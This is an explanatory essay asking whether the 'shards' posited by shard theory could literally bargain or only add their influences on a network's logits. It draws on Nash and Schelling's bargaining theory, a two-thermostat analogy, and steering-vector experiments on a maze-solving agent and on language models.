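# Whether the Parts of a Neural Network Can Bargain or Only Add Their Influences

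## What shards are and why they are said to negotiate

Shard theory is a research programme about how artificial neural networks, and perhaps human brains, come to have values. AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started it in 2022. (AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.) Its central claim is that a trained agent has many shards rather than one goal. A shard is a learned computation that is active only in some contexts and pushes the agent's decisions in a direction shaped by past reinforcement.

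People who write about shard theory have from the start described how shards interact in terms taken from markets and diplomacy, saying that shards bid, form coalitions and negotiate. Whether shards could literally do any of this depends on what happens in the network between an input and an action.

### From an input to an action, and back from a reward

A neural network is a long calculation full of adjustable numbers, called weights. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one such network, which steers an agent through a maze towards a piece of cheese. It has about 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, a type of layer suited to images. The maze goes in as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear rule, typically one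 that turns negative results into zero. A single run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it produces a raw score, called a logit, for each move open to the agent.

Logits can be any size and can be negative, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function makes them so by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

probability of move *a* = exp(logit of *a*) / sum of exp(logit) over all moves

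Suppose the logits for up, right and down are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are roughly 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The agent then picks a move at random with those probabilities. Now suppose some part of the network adds 1 to the logit for right. Up and right are now at 47% each, and down falls to 6%. Up has lost twenty percentage points even though its logit hasn't changed. Because the probabilities must total one, raising the logit for one move always lowers the probabilities of the others, so someone might understandably describe this as a contest.

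Training sets the weights' values. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and occasionally receives a reward, a number that the designers' program issues when, for example, the agent reaches the cheese. In policy gradient methods, which are common, the training algorithm then works back through the forward passes that preceded the reward and shifts each weight in the direction that would have made the chosen moves more probable. A weight that made no difference to those moves stays about the same. Reward therefore strengthens whatever was active and influential shortly beforehand, whether or not it helped earn the reward.

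Shard theory starts from that last point. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If an agent is rewarded for picking up trash, training builds up its subroutines for recognising trash, seeking it and putting it away, but the agent does not necessarily end up wanting reward.

### The juice-shard

*The shard theory of human values* (Pope and Turner, 2022) introduces shards with the example of a baby drinking juice. The taste of sugar triggers the baby's innate reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the computations that were running just before. The next time there is a juice pouch in similar surroundings, those computations are more likely to fire again and make the baby reach for it. After enough repetitions, the baby has a juice-shard.

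David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the programme, tells much the same story about a lollipop and adds some detail about the mechanism. The inborn reward circuitry might follow a rule as crude as "strengthen everything that ran in the last thirty seconds, minus whatever was already running before that". Such a rule also strengthens random twitches, but they do not keep gaining strength as reaching does, because they do not reliably lead to sugar. Shards can also chain together. If crying brings the lollipop within view, the brain reinforces both the crying and the reaching, and the two become parts of one larger shard that responds to more situations than either did.

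The word "shard" covers a wide range of things. For Udell, a shard at its simplest is a circuit that detects one kind of input and emits a fixed sequence of behaviour. Pope defined shards more broadly on the AI-safety podcast AXRP (2023), as "contextually activated decision influences". He allowed that the context may be a thought and the decision may be what to think next. For example, a shard could become active when a person is thinking rudely and redirect their thinking. A claim that is absurd about the first kind of shard might therefore be reasonable about the second.

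The maze-solver is a fair candidate for an artificial network that contains shards. During its training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent goes to it in some mazes but ignores it and heads for the corner in others. Mini and colleagues looked about halfway through the network, where 128 channels each hold a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, and found eleven channels whose numbers track where the cheese is. They then overwrote those channels with values copied from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the agent's most probable move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. So part of this network carries information about the cheese and influences the decision accordingly, although the 11% shows that its effect doesn't depend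 only on the cheese's location. The agent's behaviour also suggests that other parts of the network contribute to cheese-seeking.

### What a bid is

If the baby also has a shard for attracting adults' attention, the two shards will sometimes push it toward different actions. The baby can only do one thing, so their influences have to be combined. Pope and Turner "find it useful to view this integrative process as a kind of 'bidding'". They define the juice-shard as bidding for juice when it is active in a way that has previously made the baby more likely to carry out a plan that ends in juice.

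A bid in this sense is much thinner than an ordinary bid, which is an offer to pay. The definition doesn't require a budget, a price, or compensation for the shard whose plan loses. It depends only on what training has reinforced, and Pope and Turner, who deny that shards are full subagents, ask no more of it than that. So, unlike a person haggling, a shard can be expected to use only moves that have worked before. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who published a critical appraisal of the theory in December 2022, illustrates this with two cases. If calling up a memory of juice has tended to produce plans with juice in them, training will have strengthened that habit, and the juice-shard will keep calling up the memory at opportune moments. If drawing attention to the pouch has never been tried, there is no reason to expect the shard to do it, however well it would work.

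### From bidding to negotiation

Udell had used a richer vocabulary than this one in an overview published in August 2022, about three weeks before Pope and Turner's essay. Udell wrote that the large, intelligent shards in one head "can be fruitfully modeled as playing a negotiation game together". They can affect the world, or one another, only through their interconnections, the body's movements and the brain's continuing training on its own predictions. Their interests partly conflict and partly coincide. On this account, someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar has a coalition of shards that keeps a drinking shard quiet by staying away from anything to do with alcohol, until a stray cue activates the drinking shard and it takes over. Udell also wrote of the equilibria that shards and their coalitions reach, and of shards clever enough to scheme against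 each other. In a short definition of shard theory on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, Udell and Noosphere89 write that the shards of a large network may be intelligent enough that a good model of them would show them "playing negotiation games with each other".

This language is appealing because it seems to explain things people really do. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, brought up people who do not want Oreos near them because they know they would eat them, and Pope explained the habit in terms of shards. An agent that assigned one fixed value to biscuits and another to fitness would weigh the two and act, and would gain nothing by hiding the packet from itself. But if the biscuit-shard becomes active only when a biscuit is in view, hiding the packet makes sense, because the shards active in calmer moments can shape which shards will be active later.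 This explanation relies on context and foresight, and does not involve any shard making an offer to another.

Udell's hopes for alignment depend on shards literally bargaining. Suppose training gives an AI system a few shards that care about human values and many more that do not. Udell expects that as the system becomes more capable, the humane shards will "intelligently bargain for what we care about" and secure some share of the final goal. Even a small share of a very large future would be worth a lot. But if the humane shards only add weak influences to a total, nothing guarantees them a share.

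Pope has moved some way in the other direction. In the AXRP interview from June 2023, he still described human values as something like "negotiated coalitions", but he no longer thought shards would make every trade that benefited them and sign every worthwhile insurance contract. The difficulty is computing the terms. Each shard matters only in certain contexts, so a fair weighting would require forecasting all the contexts the agent will ever meet, then searching a space of possibilities that probably grows exponentially. Complete bargaining would therefore take too much computation, but this argument doesn't rule out limited bargaining.

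### What nobody has specified

In appraising shard theory, Chan found no specific claims about what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has, how the planner that receives the bids works, or how the bids combine into an action. Chan also found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying one in a given network. These details are needed to tell whether shards negotiate or only add their influences.

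Garrett Baker (2022), in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, had already complained that shard theory had "no way of attaching numbers to its concepts", and tried to supply some. Baker imagines two shards. One is for doughnuts, and has 10 bids to spend when there is a doughnut in the room and 5 when there is one next door. The other is for being thin, and has 10 when there is a mirror. If there are doughnuts in both rooms, adding gives the first shard 15 bids and multiplying gives it 50, and Baker leaves the choice to experiment. Baker adds that shards may be able to see one another's plans and even have commitment devices, which make promises credible, though present-day trained agents may be too simple for that. A reader asked what would stop anyone from explaining any behaviour by saying that a shard had bid for it, and whether the answer was that shards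 are supposed to be fairly farsighted maximisers of expected utility. The reply, "Basically, yes", makes a shard much more sophisticated than a circuit that reaches for juice because reaching worked before.

Baker said how a shard model could fail. For an agent in a maze, one might posit a shard for cheese and another for the top-right corner. That model is wrong if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts what the agent does, or if the function only lists every situation with the move the agent made. A year later, Mini and colleagues ran something close to the behavioural half of this test on about 5,000 mazes. They used three distances (corner to cheese, fork to cheese in a straight line, and fork to cheese in steps) to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, against 71.4% for guessing "cheese" every time, so context affects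 the agent's choice in a fairly orderly way. Their method was logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability by what amounts to a two-option softmax. It predicts the choice directly from the distances, without modelling bids.

A party to a deal has its own preferences over outcomes and its own ability to accept or refuse. The question is whether anything inside such a system is a party in this sense, or whether influences merely combine.

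We should not assume by default that shards merely combine their influences. The simplest version of that view, that influences only add, also needs testing. It is exactly right about one step in a typical network, since each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last internal layer. Before that step, the nonlinear rules between layers let one computation silence another or change what it receives, and then their joint effect is not the sum of what each would have done alone. A network's circuits may also be too entangled to divide into shards, in which case there would be no separate influences to add or parties to bargain.

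## What bargaining requires

Clear cases of bargaining, such as a buyer and a seller settling on the price of a house, can help in deciding whether shards could bargain. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have built exact models of such cases since 1950. The models differ on who ends up with what, but they share most of the same elements.

### Settling on one outcome out of many

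In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) considered two people, like an employer and a union, who have more than one way to cooperate for mutual gain and must settle on one. In the version he solved, neither can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. Both are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences.

Nash expressed preferences as utilities, numbers that measure how much a person wants each outcome, including gambles. The zero on this scale is arbitrary, so Nash set it at what each person would get without cooperating. Game theorists usually call this fallback the disagreement point.

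Nash then laid down three requirements for a solution. No other available outcome may be better for both people. If their situations are symmetrical, they must gain equally. And removing options they would not have chosen must not change the outcome they settle on. The only rule that meets all of these requirements is to pick the outcome that maximises the product of the two people's gains over their fallbacks.

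Because the units of each utility scale are also arbitrary, the proof can rescale both so that the outcome with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. No available outcome then has gains totalling more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and the first outcome, weighted heavily towards the first, would have a product above 1. So all the options fit inside a symmetrical square with one edge along the line where the gains total 2. If every point in that square were available, symmetry and the rule against waste would pick out (1, 1). Removing the unavailable points only shortens the list of options and leaves (1, 1) on it, so the answer stays the same.

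Suppose Ann and Ben can divide £100 if they agree how. If they don't agree, Ann gets £20 from someone else and Ben gets nothing. Taking money as a measure of utility and writing *x* for Ann's share, Nash's solution maximises

(*x* − 20)(100 − *x*)

The product of their gains is largest when *x* is 60, so Ann gets £60 and Ben £40. Each is then £40 better off than with no deal, and the product is 1,600. An even split would give 30 × 50, which is 1,500. If Ann's outside offer rose to £40, the solution would give her £70 and Ben £30. Ann doesn't take the outside offer in either case, but her share depends on it.

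Nash's example is a swap between Bill and Jack, who own nine small items between them and have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a slightly larger total but a smaller product. Bill gives up the ball as part of a deal that gets him the pen, which he values at 10 and Jack values at 1.

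Bargaining doesn't depend on the product rule, which is one theory of where bargainers end up. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived a different unique solution from a different set of four axioms.

### Offers, refusals and waiting

Nash's solution gives the terms of the deal but doesn't describe how anyone reaches them. The economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes bargaining as a series of offers. One person proposes a division, and the other either accepts, which ends the bargaining, or refuses and makes a counter-proposal in the next round. This can continue without limit, but a share is worth less the longer it is delayed. With a discount factor of 0.9, £1 in the next round is worth only 90p now.

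Each proposer has to think about what the other person could get by refusing. Let *v* be the share that whoever is proposing can secure. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets *v* then, which is worth 0.9*v* now. So the proposer has to offer 0.9*v*, and has no reason to offer more. The two shares make up the whole:

*v* + 0.9*v* = 1, so *v* = 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%

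The responder accepts the other 47% at once. Nobody refuses an offer or makes a second one, but the split depends on what would happen if someone did. Crawford's lecture slides, *Behavioural Economics* (2013), also give the formula for people who differ in patience. If the responder's discount factor is 0.8 and the proposer's is still 0.9, the proposer gets 71%. As both factors approach 1, each share approaches half, the split Nash's solution gives when both fallbacks are zero.

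### Making a deal hold

The economist Thomas Schelling used the word "bargaining" more broadly than Nash did. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he wrote that "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations", because what each side can achieve depends on what the other side chooses. In this sense, both a limited war and a traffic jam can be bargaining processes.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) was mostly interested in cases where a range of possible deals would leave both sides better off than no deal. Each side would then give way rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. Schelling wrote that the person who finally concedes does so because "he thinks the other will not."

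People can therefore gain by making it impossible, or at least expensive, to give way. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. The seller can now take $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller has made a similar bet never to go below $19,000, the two cannot agree on a price.

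The bet is a commitment to stand firm. People also need promises, which are commitments to the other side, whenever a deal leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. Schelling points out that a corporation's right to be sued allows it to borrow money.

Both sorts of commitment can matter in a single deal. In another of Schelling's examples, A and B are considering two projects, each of which must be done by one person alone. Each project costs 3 and is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. A would lose by doing either, so B does both, at a cost of 6 for a benefit of 8. But if B offers to do one project if A does the other, and convincingly threatens to do neither if A refuses, A accepts, because A now gets a benefit of 4 at a cost of 3. A's concession is conditional, since A gives up 3 only because B does its share. B would rather do both projects than neither, however, so the offer works only if something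 makes the threat credible.

Between them, these models suggest five conditions for bargaining:

1. There are at least two parties. Their preferences are partly opposed, but some outcome is better for each of them than having no deal.
2. Each party has a fallback.
3. Each party has a model of what the other wants or how the other will respond.
4. The parties exchange conditional offers.
5. Some form of commitment makes it credible that they will keep to the deal, or carry out their threats.

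A list drawn from textbook cases may well be too demanding, so each condition needs testing on cases that lack it.

### Which conditions are necessary

Bargaining requires preferences that are partly opposed and partly shared. In one of Schelling's informal tests, two parachutists with identical maps and no radio have to find each other, and seven out of eight people chose to meet at the bridge. That took some skill, but the parachutists had nothing to bargain over because they didn't prefer different meeting places. Bargaining is also impossible in what Schelling calls pure conflict, such as a war of extermination, because no outcome is better for both sides than fighting on.

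The fallback is necessary too. A party must be able to refuse, and refusing matters only if something else then happens. The fallback needn't be a fixed sum like Ann's £20. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to situations where each side can use threats to affect what the other would get without a deal. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the parties play another game in every round that passes without agreement, as a firm and a union might over strikes and overtime. If they are patient enough, they may delay agreement for some time, even though both are rational and have perfect information.

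Bargaining depends less on messages than it seems to. Schelling called bargaining tacit when "communication is incomplete or impossible", and tested examples on an admittedly unscientific sample of people. In one, two people each write down a claim to part of $100. Each gets what they claimed if the claims total no more than $100, and otherwise both get nothing. Any pair of claims that totals exactly $100 is stable, because a person who claimed more would get nothing and a person who claimed less would get less. Yet 36 of 40 people claimed $50. In another example, A and B each choose heads or tails, and win money only if their choices match. Two heads pay $3 to A and $2 to B, and two tails pay the reverse. Of the 22 people in B's position, 15 chose heads, the choice that favors A.

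On Schelling's reading, those 15 people chose the smaller prize because they thought A would expect them to. Nobody had offered them anything, but their concession still depended on what they expected A to do, since someone in B's place who expected A to choose tails would have chosen tails too. So the fourth condition requires a concession that depends on what the other party does or is likely to do, but it doesn't require an exchange of offers.

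Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022), in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, propose that people manage this through virtual bargaining. Each person works out what the two of them would agree on if they could talk, and then does it. Their example is a small restaurant table where two diners have to sit opposite each other. One chair faces the sea, the chair opposite has no view, and the two side chairs have half a view each. If A tries to predict where B will sit while B tries to predict where A will sit, neither can start, because each prediction depends on the other. Asking what they would agree on gives them an answer. Good friends would both take side chairs. A gangster would take the sea view and a frightened sidekick the chair opposite, because that is what they would agree on if they discussed it.

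On this theory, richer models of the other person replace messages. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) describes the most complete form of virtual bargaining as modeling every bargainer with all their particular interests and values. The diners also need common ground. If A has privately learned that B sees the sea every day, A still can't politely rush for the best chair, because B doesn't know that A knows.

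The evidence that people do this is suggestive. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, had 18 students play a prisoner's dilemma with strangers. Two players earn 30 each if both cooperate and 20 each if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 40 and leaves the other with 10. The students defected 92.5% of the time. Misyak and Chater then added a third move, the booby trap, which works like cooperating but earns 1 unit less, and anyone who defects against it gets −100. Standard game theory predicts that nobody will set the trap, since cooperating always earns slightly more, and that everyone will therefore go back to defecting. Instead, the students defected only 8.9% of the time, cooperated 69.4% of the time and set the trap 21.7% of the time.

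This looks like an unspoken deal in which both players hold back and each sets the trap often enough to deter the other from defecting. About one time in 14 is enough, because defecting against a player who sets the trap that often earns an average of 40 × 13/14 − 100/14, which is exactly 30, the same as cooperating. But slightly random choices could also explain the result. Some people would set traps at random, and it would then make sense for others not to defect. That explanation requires traps to be less common than cooperation, and they were. Misyak and Chater suggest a further experiment in which a coin toss decides the partner's move. Virtual bargainers should then set far fewer traps, because nobody can make even an imaginary deal with a coin. Slides on the theory from Warwick Business School make a similar point about anger, which they call inappropriate towards a shark because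 "sharks and people can't make bargains".

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* objects to virtual bargaining by citing the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's line that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If nobody has agreed to anything, it is unclear why either player should expect the other to comply. The idea could also be stretched until it covers everything. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* notes that people often behave as if they had negotiated, without consciously simulating a negotiation. That may be true of people, but the same description fits almost anything that produces a moderate result. Virtual bargaining usefully extends the concept of bargaining only where a party actually represents what the other would accept, and would act differently if the other would accept something else.

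Nash assumed that each party has complete knowledge of the other, which real bargainers rarely have. In experiments that Crawford describes, the economist Alvin Roth and colleagues had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets, each worth a one per cent chance of the holder's own prize. One person's prize was $5 and the other's was $20. If they didn't agree by the deadline, neither got anything. When people knew only their own prize, almost all pairs split the tickets evenly. When both knew both prizes, the person with the $5 prize often asked for more than half and got it. On average, the agreements were about halfway between an even split and the 80–20 split that would have given both people the same expected winnings.

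Knowledge of the other party changes the bargain, but people can bargain without much of it. They do need some expectation of how the other party will respond, or they couldn't tell a concession that would secure the deal from one that would be wasted. A party could get by with a rule as simple as matching whatever the other party gave last time. Evolutionary models of bargaining don't require even an expectation, because strategies that work emerge through natural selection. Across Roth's experiments, between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, so the fallback was a real possibility.

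Bargaining also doesn't require binding contracts. Bill and Jack can hand over their goods at the same time, which leaves little room for cheating. When the parties have to act at different times, repetition can replace a contract. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted not to, so the other hesitates to give first. If they divide the gifts into many small instalments, each can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than one instalment.

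Repetition helps only if people can see what they are responding to. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, analyses a person who claims resources and another who sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. When the game is repeated, the second person can deter greedy claims if both see the same imperfect signal, but may be unable to if only the second person sees it. Bargaining therefore still requires some form of commitment, meaning a reason to rely on the other side, though the prospect of losing the next instalment may be enough.

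At minimum, bargaining requires parties with partly opposed preferences and something to gain from a deal. Each party must have a fallback it could choose, and they must reach the outcome through conditional concessions. To make such concessions, a party needs some way to observe or anticipate whether the other is doing its share, and some reason to count on it. Written offers, detailed models and contracts are good ways to meet these needs, but there are others.

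### Two thermostats in one room

Orderly joint results can arise without agreement. Misyak and Chater mention flocks, which can form when each bird just adjusts its flight to its neighbours' flight. The case is harder when the result looks like a compromise between opposed preferences.

Put two thermostats in a room that loses no heat, each connected to a machine that can both heat and cool. One is set to 24 degrees and the other to 18. Each pushes heat in or out in proportion to the gap between its setting and the room's temperature. If *a* and *b* are the strengths with which they push, the temperature stops changing when the two flows cancel:

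*a*(24 − *T*) + *b*(18 − *T*) = 0, so *T* = (24*a* + 18*b*)/(*a* + *b*)

If the two thermostats push equally hard, the room settles at 21 degrees. If the first pushes twice as hard as the second, the room settles at 22. Someone reading the thermometer could easily say that the two sides compromised, and that the stronger one then got better terms.

If the thermostats had failed to agree, the room would still have settled at 21 degrees, because that is where it goes when both devices follow their rules. There is no separate fallback for a deal to improve on. Neither device has given anything up, either. At 21 degrees, the first is still pumping in as much heat as its rule prescribes for a gap of three degrees, and the second is pumping it out just as fast. Two people who cared about the electricity bill would notice that they could switch both machines off and keep the room at 21 without using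 any electricity.

The behaviour also isn't conditional in the way bargaining requires, because the first thermostat can't respond to the second's setting or to what the second would do in return. It responds only to the temperature of the room, whatever the cause. If a cold pipe that drew off the same amount of heat replaced the second thermostat, the first would carry on exactly as before.

Each thermostat pushes less as the temperature nears its setting, much as a negotiator relaxes when things are going well, but the reasons differ. In a bargaining model by the economist Rasmusen, being tougher wins a larger share of the pie but makes a breakdown more likely. Whoever has the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough. The thermostat has no breakdown to avoid, and pushes less because the gap it multiplies has become smaller.

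Strength also works differently in bargaining. Schelling's house buyer gained by giving up the freedom to pay more, and Schelling concluded that weakness in bargaining is often strength. Weakening a thermostat, however, never brings the room closer to its setting. If two thermostats start out equally strong and the first one's push is halved, the room falls from 21 degrees to 20.

Suppose the thermostats belong to two flatmates who agree to set both to 21, which keeps the room at the same temperature as during the standoff. If one flatmate turns theirs back down to 18, the room drops to 19.5 degrees, and the other, on finding out, can go back to 24. The room then returns to 21, but now with both machines running. Because the temperature is the same under the deal and after its collapse, we can distinguish these cases by checking whether one flatmate stops holding back when the other does.

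The flatmates don't have to be human. Engineers could build thermostats that rank outcomes by both temperature and electricity use. Each could move its setting one degree towards the other's, provided that the other did the same, and go back if it didn't. Starting from 24 and 18, the two devices would reach 21 in three steps, risking about as little at each step as Schelling's donors do with each instalment. They would have a fallback, the expensive standoff, and would make conditional concessions. Whether they were parties would still be debatable, since the engineers might have worked out the deal in advance and built it in. The answer would depend on whether a device rejected steps that left it worse off by its own ranking, or took them anyway because its rule required them.

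## Adding influences, and when a sum matches a bargain

In the simplest account of how shards combine, they have no dealings with one another. Each active computation raises the logits of some actions and perhaps lowers others, and the last layer adds up these contributions before the softmax. With two shards, A and B, each action would get this score:

logit = baseline + A's contribution + B's contribution

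For this picture to be additive, the contributions must be summed, and A's must depend only on A's own triggers, so that it would be the same if B were inactive. This independence rules out conditional concessions, because A can't reduce its contribution in response to anything B does.

People sometimes describe the contributions as changes in log-probability instead. The two descriptions are equivalent because an action's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every action.

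### A coalition made of two numbers

Suppose one circuit adds 2 to the logit for "eat" and another adds 1 to the logit for "leave". If those are the only options, "eat" has a probability of 73%. If a third circuit also adds 1 to "leave", both logits are 2 and the probability of "eat" drops to 50%. The two weaker circuits match the stronger one because their contributions add up. This could be described as a coalition, but neither circuit needs any information about the other, and each would still add 1 if the other were removed.

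Such a coalition can look more effective than it is when its effect is measured in probabilities. Suppose "eat" starts with a logit of 3 and "leave" with a logit of 0, and two circuits can each add 1.5 to "leave". The agent leaves 5% of the time with neither circuit active, 18% with one, and 50% with both. One circuit alone raises the probability of leaving by about 14 percentage points, while the pair raises it by 45, so an observer comparing percentage points would conclude that the circuits work better as a team.

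The effect disappears when influences are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. With two options, the log-odds are the difference between the logits, which here goes from −3 to −1.5 to 0. Each circuit adds 1.5, whatever the other does. Log-odds are therefore the right scale for testing whether influences add.

### Adding and multiplying bids

The doughnut example in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* comes with a full table of how many bids each shard has in each context:

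| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut next door | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

If a doughnut and a mirror are in the same room, adding gives each shard 11 bids and multiplying gives each 10, so this experiment can't tell the two rules apart. If there is also another doughnut next door, adding gives the doughnut shard 16 bids and the mirror shard 12, while multiplying gives them 50 and 10. Baker doesn't say how bids turn into actions, but if each shard's chance of determining the action is proportional to its bids, the doughnut shard determines it 57% of the time under adding and 83% under multiplying.

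A network that ends in a softmax ordinarily multiplies influences by adding their logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if one circuit adds log 10 to a logit and another adds log 5, the result is a factor of 50 once softmax exponentiates the total. Whether influences add therefore depends on the scale used to measure them, and the network's last layer adds them on the logit scale.

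Baker also suspects that a second doughnut in the same room should count for less than the first. That would break both rules, but it would still not involve a deal. Each of these calculations uses only one column of the table, and the doughnut shard's total does not depend on the other column.

### Adding influences to the maze-solver

Mini and colleagues tested something close to the additive picture on their maze-solving network. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted one run's activations (the network's internal numbers) from the other's. The difference, which they called the cheese vector, is the change the cheese makes to the activations about halfway through the network. They made a top-right vector similarly, by comparing a maze with a version whose paths reach further into the top-right corner. Then they added or subtracted these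 vectors while the agent was choosing its moves. Researchers call this technique steering and the vectors steering vectors.

In 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues looked at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and adding the top-right vector made it more likely to turn towards the corner. When they made both changes in one maze, both effects appeared. This surprised them, because they had thought the vectors might interfere, but it is what we would expect if the influences add. They showed the combined effect in a worked example and did not measure it across many mazes.

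A simple sum also predicts that reversing a vector reverses its effect, but adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it avoid the corner. A likely reason is that subtracting the cheese vector usually changed the agent's behaviour in the same way as removing the cheese from the maze. If the network has already registered the cheese, a second copy of that information may have little effect.

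In another experiment that bears on coalitions, they could often send the agent to a part of the maze by setting the matching number in one cheese-tracking channel to a high value. They measured success by the typical probability of each step along the direct path to the target. In mazes 13 squares wide, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven more gently. Real cheese worked better than either edit. The eleven channels push the same way because they carry much the same information, so they are a coalition only in the loose sense.

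### How far steering vectors add in language models

Researchers have since studied steering mostly in language models, networks that produce text one piece at a time, choosing each with a softmax. To make a steering vector for a trait such as nervousness, they typically average a model's activations over nervous responses and subtract the average over responses without the trait. They then multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at one layer.

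There is some reason to expect the effects to add. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the step from a model's activations to its output scores is approximately linear, so an added vector changes the scores by roughly what the vector would produce on its own. In three models, the change predicted this way correlated with the actual change in the target's probability at 0.73 to 0.84. The method fails for concepts that a model represents in a form not aligned with its outputs, and steering towards those concepts has no effect.

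The best quantitative evidence for addition comes from two influences of quite different kinds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked a language model whether it would make various statements, such as ones typical of a person who believes that life has no meaning. They pushed it towards such a persona both by steering and by putting up to 128 examples of matching answers in its prompt. Their formula for the log-odds of a matching answer is a plain sum:

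log-odds = *b* + *a* × *m* + *γ* × *N*^(1 − *α*)

Here *m* is the steering strength, *N* is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over five personas. The effect of the examples isn't proportional to their number. If *α* were 0.5, for instance, four examples would have twice the effect of one. The formula describes averages over many questions, and it breaks down when the steering is very strong.

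In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered a model with an "inventive" vector and a "nervous" vector and had another model score the responses from 0 to 100 for various traits. Carelessness, which neither vector was meant to affect, started at 2.8. The inventive vector alone raised it by 0.7 and the nervous vector alone by 7.7. Together they raised it to 11.2, exactly the starting score plus the two separate increases. But this is an easy test of addition, because the inventive vector had almost no effect on carelessness. The result mostly shows that the inventive vector didn't disturb the nervous one, which would also be true under many rules other than addition.

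In a more demanding experiment, Feng and colleagues held an "outgoing" vector fixed and varied a "compassionate" one. Extraversion scores changed by at most 1.2 points, while agreeableness scores rose from 85.3 to 91.0 to 96.2, and then only to 98.4 as they neared the top of the scale. Any score with a maximum will flatten like this, even if the influences behind it add perfectly.

Some apparent conflict and cooperation between vectors is also just arithmetic. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In *ORBIT* (2026), the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45 at one layer, and those for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46. If all the vectors have length 1, adding "expert" to "concise" reduces the push towards concision from 1 to 0.55, while adding "empathetic" to "casual"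 raises the push towards a casual tone to 1.46. *ORBIT* also notes that longer vectors can dominate a sum.

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a theorem about this overlap. Under its assumptions, if two traits overlap by 0.46, the second vector needs a strength of only about 0.54, plus an allowance for error, because the first vector already supplies the rest. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) found that earlier evidence on adding vectors was mixed. In their experiments on four models, vectors nearly at right angles combined more reliably than vectors that overlapped. The researchers tested only three attributes, so they offer this as a conjecture.

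Other failures are harder to explain by addition alone. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing styles and compared several ways of applying two at once. Every method weakened the styles, by 16 to 40 points out of 100, and one style often dominated. Some methods averaged the vectors, which halves each one, so addition alone would explain weaker styles there. But applying each vector at full strength in its own layer still weakened the styles by 19 points in one model and 27 in the other, and much of the text became incoherent. With four vectors, most methods produced little or none of the intended styles.

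Part of the explanation is that each layer of a language model rescales its input to a standard size before working on it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that, because of this rescaling, the later layers' response to an added vector stays within a fixed limit, however strong the vector becomes. The response therefore cannot keep growing in proportion to the vector's strength.

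Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, compared adding vectors with adding changes to a model's weights. They trained one model to use elaborate analogies, another to use bullet points and a third to use archaic language. Their ideal combination is a sum that starts with each possible next word's log-probability in the original model and adds the change each trained behaviour makes to it. Adding the three sets of weight changes came fairly close to this ideal, producing the intended behaviours 78% of the time. Extra terms for interactions between the behaviours raised this only to 80%.

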